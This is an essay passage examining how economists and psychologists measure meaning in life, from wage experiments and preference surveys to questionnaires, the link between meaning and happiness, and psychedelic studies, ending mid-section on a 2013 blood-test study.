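Economists have mostly ignored these questions because they ignored meaning. *The Economics of Meaning* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and McCafferty, 2004) argues for including it. The paper suggests that people who look for meaning may want several different things, such as certainty about what they value, a connection to other people or to the future, a sense of free will, or a way to make sense of their lives. Loewenstein had earlier studied the writings of mountaineers, who regularly choose cold, hunger and danger over comfort. Their choice is hard to explain if people care only about consumption and leisure.

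In the theorem, utility represents whatever people choose, with no restrictions on what they care about, so an economist can rightly reply that it leaves nothing out. But to predict anything, an economist has to specify what people are choosing between. A model that includes only wages and effort will give wrong predictions if people also care whether their work has a point.

In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) tested whether the meaning of a task affects how little pay people will accept for doing it. They used a deliberately modest definition, counting work as meaningful if somebody acknowledges it or if it has some purpose. In their first experiment, 104 MIT students searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter s. They earned 55 cents for the first sheet and 5 cents less for each sheet after that, and could stop whenever they chose. One group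 put their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked each sheet over before filing it. For a second group, the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking at them, and for a third, the experimenter put them straight into a shredder.

| What happened to the work | Average sheets completed | Average wage at which students stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter checked and filed it | 9.03 | 14.85 cents |
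| The experimenter ignored it | 6.77 | 26.14 cents |
| The experimenter shredded it | 6.34 | 28.29 cents |

Nearly half the students in the first group continued until the pay reached zero. If students had cared only about money and effort, those in the shredding group should have done the most, because they could have cheated undetected. The small difference between the ignored group and the shredding group wasn't statistically significant, so acknowledgement seems to have mattered much more than whether the work survived.

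In the second experiment, 40 male Harvard students built Lego figures called Bionicles. Each figure had 40 pieces and took about ten minutes to build at first. Students earned $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that. Half the students saw their finished figures collect on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next, then handed back the same pieces. Ariely and colleagues called this second half the Sisyphus group. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the Sisyphus group 7.2. The median student stopped at $1.01 in the first group and at $1.40 in the second, so avoiding the Sisyphus treatment was worth roughly 39 cents a figure.

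When the figures stayed on the desk, students who built their first figure faster went on to build more (correlation 0.45). In the Sisyphus group the correlation was −0.27, which wasn't statistically different from zero. Pointlessness seems to have removed the advantage of being good at the task, so it didn't act just like a fixed deduction from the wage.

These experiments probably don't put a price on meaningfulness itself. Ariely and colleagues note that the task was equally futile in both groups by any objective standard, and that all the students were contributing equally to research. If so, the students gave up money because of a difference in *felt* meaning. They may also have found it annoying or insulting to watch someone destroy their work, and a hedonist would say they gave up the money to avoid that unpleasantness.

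Studies of real jobs involve larger sums. Economists have asked whether people accept lower wages to work for non-profit organisations, and whether scientists accept lower wages to be able to publish their research. A simple comparison of wages is unreliable because more able people may get jobs that are both better paid and more meaningful. Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing the job offers that each young biologist received, and found that those that allowed more science paid less. But biologists may also want to publish to advance their careers, so they may accept some of the pay cut in order to earn more later.

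*Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning*, a review in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, concludes that nonmonetary features of a job have substantial effects on satisfaction, productivity and how much people work. In a 2018 survey by the coaching company BetterUp, 2,285 American professionals said they would give up, on average, 23% of their future lifetime earnings for a job that was always meaningful. Respondents did not actually have to give up any earnings, and BetterUp sells services that promise more fulfilling work.

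### Weighing meaning against the rest of life

Wages reveal how people trade meaning against money. To compare it with pleasure, family and health, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, gave 4,608 American adults a series of imaginary choices. In each personal choice, the two options differed in between two and six aspects of life, which the computer picked at random from a list of 113. One option might offer somewhat more meaning and the other much more pleasure. From the answers, they estimated how much weight people gave to each aspect:

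| Aspect of life | Weight | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 | 1 |
| Being a good person and living by your values | 0.40 | 4 |
| Your sense that your life is meaningful and has value | 0.32 | 10 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 | 11 |
| Your sense that you are making a difference to others | 0.29 | 18 |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 | 39 |
| Your sense of purpose | 0.25 | 47 |
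| Feeling part of something bigger than yourself | 0.20 | 71 |
| The amount of pleasure in your life | 0.20 | 73 |

A weight of 0.32 means that moving the "much higher" level of meaning from one option to the other shifted the average answer by 32% of the response scale. Meaning counted for 1.6 times as much as pleasure, but the figure depends heavily on the wording. "Purpose" and "something bigger than yourself", which are also common descriptions of meaning, got much lower weights. Most of the descriptions refer to a sense or a feeling, so people were mainly weighing felt meaning.

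The weights also apply only to small changes from people's current lives. If most Americans already have plenty of pleasure, they may give additional pleasure a low weight even if a life without any would be terrible. We therefore can't use the table to compare an ordinary life with the life of the blissful mind, which has far more pleasure than anyone in the survey and no meaning.

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) made the choices more precise. People first rated 126 aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then chose between changes of one to eight points from their own ratings. If someone is indifferent between 2 more points of meaning and 6 more points of pleasure, a point of meaning is worth three times as much to them as a point of pleasure. The main analysis used 574,282 such choices by 896 people.

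Survey respondents valued their children's health most, at 67 times the average aspect, while standard measures of happiness and life satisfaction were worth only about 1.6 to 2 times the average. In a revised summary, Benjamin and colleagues say that happiness, life satisfaction and meaning are all important, but that people value family, money and health more. Slides from a talk about their survey list "Meaning and Fulfillment" eighth among fifteen groups of aspects, behind feelings and relationships.

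That ranking may understate how much people want meaning. The choices hold everything else constant, so the weight on meaning leaves out whatever meaning comes from a healthy, happy family. Family is what Americans mention most often when asked what makes their lives meaningful. A small weight on "meaning" could show only that people don't want much more of it once their families are well.

Feeling generous and doing one's duty ranked only 107th and 103rd of the 126 aspects. If meaning comes from benefiting others, what people want is a very poor guide to what would make their lives more meaningful. People may also have understated how much they care about status, since they gave lower weights to things that are embarrassing to want. However, embarrassment explained only about 15% of the variation between aspects.

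Turning these weights into a score for each person's life raises further problems. Benjamin and colleagues point out that someone has to choose the unit, just as the relative value of grapes and watermelons depends on whether we count or weigh them. In their data, the ranking hardly changed when they replaced points with standard deviations, a measure of how much people's ratings differ. Van der Deijl has a more basic objection to the 2012 version, which pooled everyone's answers. A woman who cares far more about achievement than her neighbours do would get a score based on their priorities. Giving each person their own weights would take an enormous number of questions, because how much meaning matters to someone may change when their health collapses, and even five aspects at four levels each produce 1,024 combinations.

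In an earlier paper, *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin and colleagues asked people which of two options they would choose and which would give them greater well-being, such as happiness or life satisfaction. The answers usually matched, but not always. People's expected sense of purpose helped explain their choices even after accounting for their expected well-being, as did control over their lives, family happiness and status. This counts against psychological hedonism, which implies that people choose meaning only because they expect it to make them happier, but not against hedonism about well-being.

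In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness* (2020), Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich one, full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. The happy life was the most popular in every country, and between about 7% and 17% chose the rich one. They also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said that undoing it would have made their lives psychologically richer, rather than happier or more meaningful.

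Asking people to choose one of three labels doesn't show how much happiness they would trade for meaning, and someone who picks the happy life may assume that it would also be meaningful. A standard gamble could do better. An experimenter could offer people a happy but meaningless life for certain, or a gamble between a life that is both happy and meaningful and one that is neither. The experimenter would vary the chance of the better life until the person had no preference between the two options, and that chance would show how much meaning is worth to them compared with happiness. Someone who took the gamble even with a one-in-a-million chance of the better life would be choosing as though meaning had lexical priority over happiness.

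## What questionnaires about meaning measure

A gamble can show how much someone wants a meaningful life, but psychologists usually just ask people how meaningful their lives are, so the answers are about felt meaning. To use these answers as economists use utility, we need to know whether they measure something other than happiness, and whether equal steps on the answer scale stand for equal amounts of whatever they measure.

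### How psychologists build a scale

Older scales mixed meaning with mood. Steger, Frazier and colleagues (2006), in *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, point out that they included statements such as "I feel really good about my life". Scores on one of them, the Purpose in Life Test, had a correlation of 0.78 with positive emotion. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no tendency to rise or fall together.)

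Steger and colleagues wrote 83 statements, kept 44 that were clear and didn't mention emotions, and gave them to 151 psychology students. They then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. The two main groups were about having meaning and looking for it. After further tests, they kept the five best statements from each.

People answer from 1 ("absolutely untrue") to 7 ("absolutely true"). Someone might answer the five statements about having meaning, which make up the Presence scale, like this:

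| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| I understand my life's meaning | 5 | 5 |
| My life has a clear sense of purpose | 6 | 6 |
| I have a good sense of what makes my life meaningful | 5 | 5 |
| I have discovered a satisfying life purpose | 4 | 4 |
| My life has no clear purpose | 2 | 6 |

The last statement is negative, so its score is 8 minus the answer. The total is 26 on a scale from 5 to 35, slightly above the average of about 24 among the American students.

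Psychologists usually use Cronbach's alpha to check whether the statements belong together. The formula is α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. Alpha for the Presence scale was about 0.86. With five statements, that requires an average correlation of about 0.55, since 2.75 / 3.2 ≈ 0.86. But a researcher can get a high alpha by asking nearly the same question several times. Three of the five Presence statements are about purpose, and none is about whether the person's life benefits anyone.

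Seventy students answered the questionnaire twice, a month apart, and their two scores correlated 0.70. Steger and colleagues also asked friends and relatives to answer as they thought the student would. These answers correlated only 0.28 with the student's first answers and 0.39 with the second. Other people can apparently tell a little about how meaningful someone finds their life, but this doesn't test whether the life *is* meaningful, because the friends and relatives were guessing what the student would say.

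Having meaning and looking for it were weakly related in the American samples, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.30. *Positive childhood experiences and life satisfaction among Chinese college students* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.72 and added the two scores together to measure meaning in life. Where people search mainly because they feel something is missing, the same sum would give a decent score to someone desperately looking for meaning, so even a well-tested questionnaire may need different scoring in different places.

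### Coherence, purpose and significance

In *The three meanings of meaning in life*, Martela and Steger divided felt meaning into three parts. Coherence is the sense that one's life is comprehensible, purpose is the sense of having core goals and a direction, and significance is the sense that one's life has value and is worth living.

Martela and Steger (2022), in *The role of significance relative to the other dimensions of meaning*, built an eleven-statement scale to measure coherence, purpose and significance separately. Coherence is measured with statements such as "I can easily make sense of my life", and significance with statements such as "My life is full of value". In three samples of Americans, scores for the three parts correlated between 0.73 and 0.87, but a model with three underlying factors fitted the answers better than a model with one. In a separate experiment, 241 people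 read about fictional lives and could tell which were high in coherence, purpose or significance. People therefore seem to distinguish the three, even though those who score their own lives high on one mostly score them high on the others.

Significance is the part of meaning closest to what people find missing from the blissful mind, but its scale may partly measure energy. In one sample, significance correlated 0.85 with purpose and 0.87 with vitality, which people rate with statements such as "I feel alive and vital". Someone full of energy will readily agree that every day feels worth living, whatever they do with their days.

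Other researchers prefer to measure mattering, the sense that one's life makes a difference to the world. They ask people whether they agree that even in a thousand years it would "still matter whether I existed or not". Plenty of people who value their lives would disagree. In *Meaning is about mattering*, Costin and Vignoles (2020) tested whether coherence, purpose or mattering leads people to judge their lives meaningful, and found some sign that mattering best predicted those judgements over the following month. If so, giving the blissful mind felt meaning would be harder than it seems. A designer could make it feel that its bliss was worth having, but it would need beliefs about a world outside itself to feel that it mattered.

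### One question for a whole country

National surveys rarely have room for ten statements. Since 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked people to what extent they feel the things they do in their lives are worthwhile, on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended this question to national statistical offices in guidelines it published in 2013 and updated in 2025. The Global Flourishing Study, which published its first main results in 2025, put the question to more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, along with a statement about understanding one's purpose in life.

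How researchers word and count a single question can make a large difference. Viklund and Forsman (2022), in *Exploring the Nuanced Links Between Internet Use and Subjective Well-Being*, analysed a survey of 9,386 older people in Finland and Sweden. About 80% called their lives meaningful, but the share depended heavily on age:

| Age | Life is meaningful | Happy | Satisfied with life |
|---|---|---|---|
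| 65 | 88% | 84% | 94% |
| 75 | 78% | 78% | 94% |
| 85 | 57% | 63% | 93% |

Between the ages of 65 and 85, the share who found life meaningful fell by about 30 percentage points, while satisfaction hardly changed. Very old people may be satisfied with lives that no longer feel meaningful, but the gap may also come from the answers people could choose. The satisfaction question allowed only yes or no, whereas the other two questions had five possible answers, which Viklund and Forsman combined into two groups. Someone with mixed feelings might say yes to being satisfied and still choose a middling answer about meaning. The table doesn't show how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

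### Evidence that meaning and happiness come apart

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013), in *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, surveyed 397 American adults three times over a month. They let people decide for themselves what "happy" and "meaningful" meant. Happiness and felt meaning correlated 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another, so people with more of one usually had more of the other. To find differences, Baumeister and colleagues calculated how strongly other things went with happiness among people with equal felt meaning, and with felt meaning among equally happy people:

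| | Happiness, at equal felt meaning | Felt meaning, at equal happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Finds life easy | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Finds life a struggle | −0.43 | 0.08 |
| Is healthy | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Share of time feeling good | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Can afford what they need | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Share of time feeling bored | −0.20 | −0.22 |

Happiness was associated with getting what one needs, while a sense of meaning was associated with giving to others, thinking about the past and future, and even worry and stress. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) summarises the research as describing a happy life with little meaning as carefree, less altruistic and not much concerned with the past or future. That is fairly close to the life of the blissful mind.

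These figures are easy to misread because they compare equally happy people. Suppose health correlates 0.40 with happiness and 0.28 with felt meaning, and happiness and felt meaning correlate 0.70. Among equally happy people, the correlation between health and felt meaning is proportional to 0.28 − 0.40 × 0.70, which is zero. Healthy people in this example find their lives more meaningful, but only as much as their extra happiness would predict. Comparing equally happy people can also reverse the sign of a correlation. If stress correlates −0.30 with happiness and −0.10 with felt meaning, it correlates about +0.16 with felt meaning among equally happy people, although stressed people on the whole find their lives less meaningful. The results therefore aren't evidence that worrying more would add meaning to someone's life. Baumeister and colleagues also call the results tentative, because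 they calculated so many correlations that some would look important by chance.

Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener's *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014) used Gallup polls from 132 countries. It found that people in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to find their lives meaningful, partly because they were more religious. The Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life* adds that richer countries had higher suicide rates. The Global Flourishing Study later found a similar pattern, with several rich countries doing well on financial security but relatively badly on meaning.

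Oishi noted that within the United States, people who are more satisfied also find more meaning. This is compatible with richer countries reporting more satisfaction but less meaning on average. Suppose two people in a poor country rate their satisfaction at 3 and 5 and their meaning at 7 and 9, while two in a rich country rate their satisfaction at 7 and 9 and their meaning at 5 and 7. In each country the more satisfied person finds more meaning, but the rich country has twice the average satisfaction and less average meaning. This couldn't happen if felt meaning and satisfaction were the same thing.

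It could happen, though, if people in different countries use the words differently. Bujacz, Vittersø and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring hedonia and eudaimonia as motives for activities*, checked whether Polish and North American students used a scale of motives in the same way. The statements grouped together in much the same way for both, but Polish and North American students with the same underlying motives gave different answers, so comparing the two groups' averages made no sense. Researchers can't run this check on a single question. Oishi and Diener's result is probably too large and too consistent with the newer surveys to come only from translation, but the exact gap between two countries means little.

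People with poor mental health provide another useful test, because many of them feel bad much of the time. *How Eudaimonia Impacts Global and Differential Life Satisfaction* (Arnold and Muschalla, 2026) reports a survey of 394 Germans that used a scale covering purpose, effort and developing one's potential. Of the 128 people with mental health problems, 55 (43%) scored at or above the average, compared with 70% of the others. Feeling bad makes a high score less likely but doesn't rule it out.

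### Evidence that they hardly differ

Psychologists often call pleasure and satisfaction "hedonic" well-being, and meaning, growth and the use of one's abilities "eudaimonic" well-being, after Aristotle's word for living well. In 2016, David Disabato and colleagues tested this division with 7,617 adults from 109 countries and estimated a correlation of 0.96 between the two underlying factors. Todd Kashdan, who worked on the research, describes it in *How Many Ways Can We Measure Well-Being?* in The Creativity Post. He also reports a correlation of 0.98 from a later comparison between satisfaction and positive emotion, taken together, and Martin Seligman's five-part PERMA model. He takes this to mean "Zero differences".

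These correlations are much higher than Baumeister's 0.70 partly because they are corrected for measurement error. People misread statements or tick the wrong box, and random mistakes like these make two scores less closely correlated than the things they measure. A scale's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random error. To correct a correlation, we divide it by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.70 and the reliabilities are 0.85 and 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.70 / √(0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 0.85.

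The correction works because random errors spread out each set of scores without making the two sets rise or fall together. It removes only random error. Someone who tends to agree with every statement will score higher on both, and so will someone who happens to be in a good mood that day. The correction magnifies the false similarity this creates. Costin and Vignoles designed their questions to avoid the effect of agreeing with everything, but most scales are not designed this way.

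Even so, random error explains only part of the gap between 0.70 and 0.96. The result also depends on which scale of meaning researchers use, as we can see by applying the same correction to several of them, with alpha as the reliability:

| Measure of meaning | Compared with | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence scale (Steger and colleagues) | Life satisfaction | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Purpose in Life Test, same students | Life satisfaction | 0.69 | 0.79 |
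| Three questions (Baumeister and colleagues) | Happiness | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Significance scale (Martela and Steger) | Life satisfaction | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The first two rows come from the same 70 students, so the difference between them is very unlikely to reflect a difference in felt meaning. The Purpose in Life Test includes statements about mood, while Steger and colleagues chose statements that avoid it. The scales that Disabato and colleagues used cover much more than meaning, including self-acceptance, good relationships and control over one's surroundings. Someone who accepts themselves and gets on well with others will naturally be more satisfied. Positive emotion is one of PERMA's five parts, so some overlap with happiness is built in.

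A correlation near 1 can also depend heavily on the statistical model. In the study that reported the 0.98 correlation, letting each question reflect both underlying factors produced two factors that correlated 0.85 and matched neither theory. This result still supports the study's conclusion that the two theories don't pick out two kinds of well-being.

Motives are easier to separate than feelings. Bujacz and colleagues asked students how much they seek pleasure, relaxation or the chance to "develop the best in oneself". The answers fitted a model with separate factors for pleasure, comfort and self-development well, but fitted a one-factor model badly. Perhaps people pursue pleasure and growth for different reasons but usually end up feeling similar about their lives.

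Some psychologists reject the division of happiness into two kinds. Kashdan, Biswas-Diener and King (2008) criticised it in *Reconsidering happiness*, and Besika (2023), in *An everlasting love*, calls it a false dichotomy. Part of her argument is that Aristotle and Aristippus, an ancient defender of pleasure, were making claims about how people should live, and that self-reports can't decide between them. If she is right, a correlation of 0.98 between two questionnaires is little help in deciding whether pleasure is all there is to living well.

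*From happiness to meaning*, a review by Akhter, Kumar and Shaheen (2026), suggests that psychologists have often not established that their concepts are distinct. Researchers had properly done so for only two of ten important pairs of concepts. The concepts in the other eight pairs may still be distinct, since few researchers had run the more demanding tests.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that felt meaning is the same thing as happiness. The lengths of people's left and right arms correlate almost perfectly, but a surgeon could lengthen one without changing the other. In ordinary lives, the same friends, work and health may cause both happiness and felt meaning. Hedonium would produce pleasure without any of these causes, so surveys of ordinary people are a poor guide to how much meaning its minds would feel.

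### What a good mood does to the answers

Experiments can show whether happiness itself changes people's answers. Laura King and colleagues reported six studies in *Positive Affect and the Experience of Meaning in Life* (2006). People found more meaning on days when they felt more positive emotion. In some of the experiments, raising people's mood also raised their ratings of how meaningful their lives were, although nothing else about their lives had changed.

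One explanation is that feeling good is part of feeling that life is meaningful. If so, people in a good mood do have more felt meaning and report it accurately. *Beyond the Search for Meaning* describes felt meaning as a common experience that arises from everyday circumstances, which fits the idea that a good mood could supply some of it. The blissful mind would then have at least some felt meaning from its pleasure alone.

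Alternatively, mood may distort the report. People asked a hard question about their whole lives may mistake a good mood at that moment for a judgement about their lives. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that people telephoned on sunny days reported being more satisfied with their lives than people telephoned on rainy days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer first mentioned the weather. Researchers could test ratings of meaning in a similar way, by telling people that a piece of music has cheered them up. If people who know this no longer give higher ratings, mood was probably misleading them. If their ratings stay high, mood is more likely to be part of the feeling of meaning. The test would need a large sample, because later and much bigger studies found that weather and mood had little or no effect on reported satisfaction.

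King and colleagues also suggested that a good mood may make people more sensitive to whether a situation is meaningful. If so, a good mood might sometimes make their answers *more* accurate.

Martela, Ryan and Steger (2018) considered whether happiness and felt meaning go together because they have the same causes, such as choosing freely, being good at things, having close relationships and helping others. Shared causes might explain much of the correlation in surveys, but they explain the experiments less naturally, because changing someone's mood in a laboratory doesn't give them new friends or skills.

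Whether mood is part of felt meaning or a source of error hardly matters to someone who wants to measure how meaningful a life *is*. Cheerful music can't change what a person has achieved or whom they have helped, so if it adds two points to their score, those points aren't evidence about the value of their life.

### Whether the steps are equal

Adding or averaging answers assumes that each step on the scale stands for the same amount of meaningfulness. Strictly speaking, the numbers only give an order. Choosing 6 rather than 5 indicates that someone finds their life more meaningful, but not by how much.

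Two groups with the same average score on a questionnaire may differ in their average amount of meaning, and the answers alone don't determine which group has more. For example, on a three-point scale, a group of two people who both answer 2 has the same average score as a group in which one person answers 1 and the other 3. If the answers 1, 2 and 3 stand for amounts of 1, 2 and 10, the first group averages 2 and the second 5.5. If they stand for amounts of 1, 9 and 10, the first group averages 9 and the second still averages 5.5.

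Some comparisons avoid this problem. If one group answers 2 and 3 and another answers 1 and 3, the first group has the higher average whatever the size of the steps between answers. But Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), argue that even these comparisons are unreliable. People who give the same answer can feel differently, so those who answered 3 in the second group might feel far better than those who answered 3 in the first. Bond and Lang showed that other assumptions about the underlying feelings could reverse several well-known findings about happiness.

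Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. Researchers can use them to count how many people in a country find their lives meaningful enough to say yes, but not to measure how far above or below that point anyone is. A country where everyone finds life just meaningful enough to say yes would score higher than one where most people find it profoundly meaningful but a few say no.

Defenders reply that a mathematically possible reversal may still be very unlikely. Reversing a result might require the top step to be worth many times as much as the one below it, and people probably don't use scales that way. Andrew Oswald found that when people rated their own height on a scale without units, their ratings rose roughly in line with their height in centimetres. So people seem to use equal steps, at least for something they can see.

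Caspar Kaiser and Oswald (2022) then compared people's answers with what they did afterwards. In data on about 700,000 people in Britain, Germany and Australia, those less satisfied with their homes, partners or jobs were more likely to leave them, and the chance of leaving changed by a similar amount with each step on the scale. This is good evidence that the answers contain real information, but weaker evidence that the steps are equal, because nobody knows whether the chance of leaving rises evenly with dissatisfaction. If the steps were uneven and people's reactions were uneven in the opposite way, the chance of leaving would still change by a similar amount with each step. These tests were also about satisfaction, and a similar test for meaning would need some behaviour that depends on felt meaning and not much on happiness.

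People may also use the same scale differently. Benjamin and colleagues, who also ran the surveys of what people want, tested this in a 2023 working paper by giving about 3,350 people calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. They found large differences in scale use, some of which were correlated with age, education and similar characteristics. Correcting for the differences in scale use changed some of the usual findings about well-being.

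Calibration is harder for meaning. Suppose Noor and Tom both rate their own lives at 6, and then rate the life of a fictional schoolteacher. Noor gives the teacher 4 and Tom gives her 8. If they agree about how meaningful the teacher's life is, Tom uses higher numbers for the same amount of meaning, and Noor finds her own life more meaningful than he finds his. But they may disagree because Tom admires people who help children, while Noor thinks a meaningful life needs great art or discoveries. A researcher who treated this disagreement as a difference in scale use would remove from the data a disagreement about what makes a life meaningful, which is what philosophers of meaning argue about.

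### What a perfect questionnaire would miss

A questionnaire unaffected by mood or random error, with equal steps that everyone used in the same way, would give an interval scale of felt meaning. The Meaning in Life Questionnaire tells people that "there are no right or wrong answers", which is reasonable if the aim is to find out how they see their lives. But people can be wrong about whether their lives are meaningful, unless a meaningful life is just one that feels meaningful.

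Baumeister and colleagues say that missionaries, political activists and terrorists can have highly meaningful lives without being happy. This is plausible as a claim about felt meaning. A terrorist may have a clear purpose, a coherent view of the world and no doubt that he matters, so he could score 35 out of 35 on the Presence scale. But on Stevenson's theory that meaning is net benefit to others, his life might have less meaning than that of someone who stayed at home and watched television.

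People with good values can be mistaken too. Imagine a biochemist who spends thirty years developing a treatment for a rare disease, based on an early result that her assistant faked. The treatment does nothing, but she dies believing that it will save thousands of children. On every questionnaire she reports that she understands her life's meaning and has found a satisfying purpose, and her friends correctly predict her answers. She and her friends are right about how she feels, even though her work has helped no patients.

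## Whether meaningfulness is a physical property

Suppose the biochemist whose assistant faked the early result has a double. For thirty years the double's brain goes through the same states, but her assistant is honest and her treatment saves thousands of children. A perfect brain scanner would give the same readings for both women. If the double's life was more meaningful, the scanner can't have measured meaningfulness. But the difference between their lives may still be physical, because it lies in what the treatments did inside patients' bodies.

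People who call meaningfulness physical could mean any of these claims:

- Correlation: meaningful lives, or moments that feel meaningful, tend to occur together with a certain physical state.
- Dependence, which philosophers call supervenience: two worlds with all the same physical facts can't differ in how meaningful anyone's life is.
- Identity: being meaningful is the same thing as having a certain physical property, as lightning is the same thing as an electrical discharge.

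Chess shows how one thing can depend on another without being identical to it. Given the rules, whether White can force a win depends entirely on where the pieces stand, whose turn it is and a few facts about earlier moves. If two games match in all these respects, White can force a win in both or in neither. But people play with wooden pieces, on screens and by post, and there is no ordinary physical property that all winning positions have and nothing else has.

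Meaningfulness could depend on physical facts, or even be a physical property, without anyone being able to measure it. Similarly, someone could list every physical arrangement from which White can win at chess and call the whole list one physical property. Winning positions would then share a physical property in name, but this wouldn't help anyone to play, because for most positions nobody can work out whether White has a forced win.

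Meaningfulness could depend entirely on physical facts without being a physical property. G. E. Moore denied that goodness is a natural property, yet he accepted that two things exactly alike in their nature must have the same intrinsic value. Some people reject even this dependence. If life gets its purpose from God, two physically identical worlds might differ in meaning because God exists in only one of them.

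### Drugs that add felt meaning

Felt meaning is an experience, so it is a better candidate for a brain state than meaningfulness itself. In 2017 Katrin Preller and colleagues in Zurich reported an experiment on how LSD changes felt meaning. Volunteers supplied songs that mattered to them, and the researchers added music the volunteers had rated as meaning little to them. Barrett, Preller and colleagues reanalysed the brain scans in *Serotonin 2A Receptor Signaling Underlies LSD-induced Alteration of the Neural Response* (2017) and reported that the meaningless music was free jazz for 21 of 24 people and folk for the other three.

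The University of Zurich's *LSD alters perception via serotonin receptors* describes an experiment in which each volunteer was tested on three days, two weeks apart. On each day, they took a placebo, LSD, or LSD an hour after ketanserin, a drug that blocks the brain's serotonin 2A receptors. They then lay in a scanner and rated 20-second music excerpts from 1 ("not at all" meaningful) to 4 ("very"). On LSD, they found personal meaning in music they had called meaningless, but this effect disappeared when they took ketanserin first.

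In a related experiment with 24 people, *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states* found that ketanserin blocked all of LSD's subjective effects. Because the drug blocked every effect, and not only the added meaning, this result doesn't show that these receptors produce meaning. Ketanserin also seems to have returned the volunteers to normal rather than making their favourite songs meaningless. Ordinary felt meaning may therefore depend much less on these receptors than the meaning LSD adds does.

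Psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, acts on the same receptors. The pharmacologist Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave it to 36 people who had never taken a hallucinogen and regularly took part in religious or spiritual activities. Science News' *Chemical Enlightenment* reports that 25 of them ranked the session among the five most meaningful and spiritually significant events of their lives, although 11 of the 36 felt extreme fear or dread. *Mystical-type experiences occasioned by psilocybin mediate the attribution of personal meaning* (2008) reports that 58% still ranked it among their five most personally meaningful experiences fourteen months later.

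*Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy* (Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues, 2025) found an even higher share among 24 clergy from several religions, 79% of whom put at least one of their two sessions among the five most psychologically meaningful experiences of their lives. But a Johns Hopkins audit found that two of the trial's funders had worked on the research, one of them leading the analysis of what participants said, and that the ethics board had not known who was funding it.

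People who volunteer for such trials may expect something profound, and most can tell whether they have taken the real drug. Expectation and setting probably don't explain everything, though. *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin* describes a mindfulness retreat where 35% of those on psilocybin ranked the experience in their top five. Most of those on a placebo compared it with experiences they have between once a month and once every five years. The effect looks weaker outside trials. *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health* reports a survey in which only about 30% of users ranked the experience in their top ten.

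A meaningful afternoon isn't the same as a meaningful life. Roseby, Kettner and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced meaning in life following psychedelic use*, therefore looked at the Presence scale of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which runs from 5 to 35:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People attending psychedelic retreats | 20.4 | 24.3 (four weeks) |
| Healthy volunteers, 25 mg of psilocybin | 21.1 | 24.5 (two weeks) |
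| Depressed patients, psilocybin | 12.3 | 19.6 (six weeks) |
| Depressed patients, escitalopram | 12.7 | 16.9 (six weeks) |

The healthy volunteers had earlier taken 1 mg, a dose too small to have much effect, and their scores hardly changed. Escitalopram is an ordinary antidepressant, and the difference between it and psilocybin wasn't statistically significant. Recovering from depression, or the therapy both groups received, may explain much of the patients' gain. The retreat figures may be too favourable, because 843 people answered the questionnaire beforehand and only 399 answered four weeks later.

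Some of these people's lives may really have become more meaningful, for instance if a session led someone to make peace with her sister. The free jazz is a clearer case because the music had not changed and the participants had only taken a capsule.

Brain scans can already track some of the experience. *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* (Stoliker, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 62 first-time psilocybin users as they rested, meditated, listened to music and watched a film. Half of them later ranked their psilocybin experience among the most meaningful of their lives. A program learned to identify which of the four activities each person was doing from their brain activity. The more accurately it did this under psilocybin, the more mystical the person said the experience had been (correlation 0.64). This is evidence of correlation in the sense above, and it concerns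 mystical experience, which isn't quite the same as felt meaning.

If drugs can add felt meaning, a designer could try to produce it directly, as with pleasure. The drugs in these experiments may need music or some other experience to act on, much as hedonic hotspots need a taste, but a designer could supply that too. Maximising felt meaning would then face the same objection as maximising pleasure, because the minds would still achieve nothing and matter to nobody.

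### A dispute about genes

Blood tests once seemed to offer another physical measure. In 2013 the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, the genomics researcher Steven Cole and colleagues took blood from 80 healthy adults who had answered 14 questions about their well-being. Three were about hedonic well-being, and the rest were about eudaimonic well-being, which includes purpose, growth and contributing to society.

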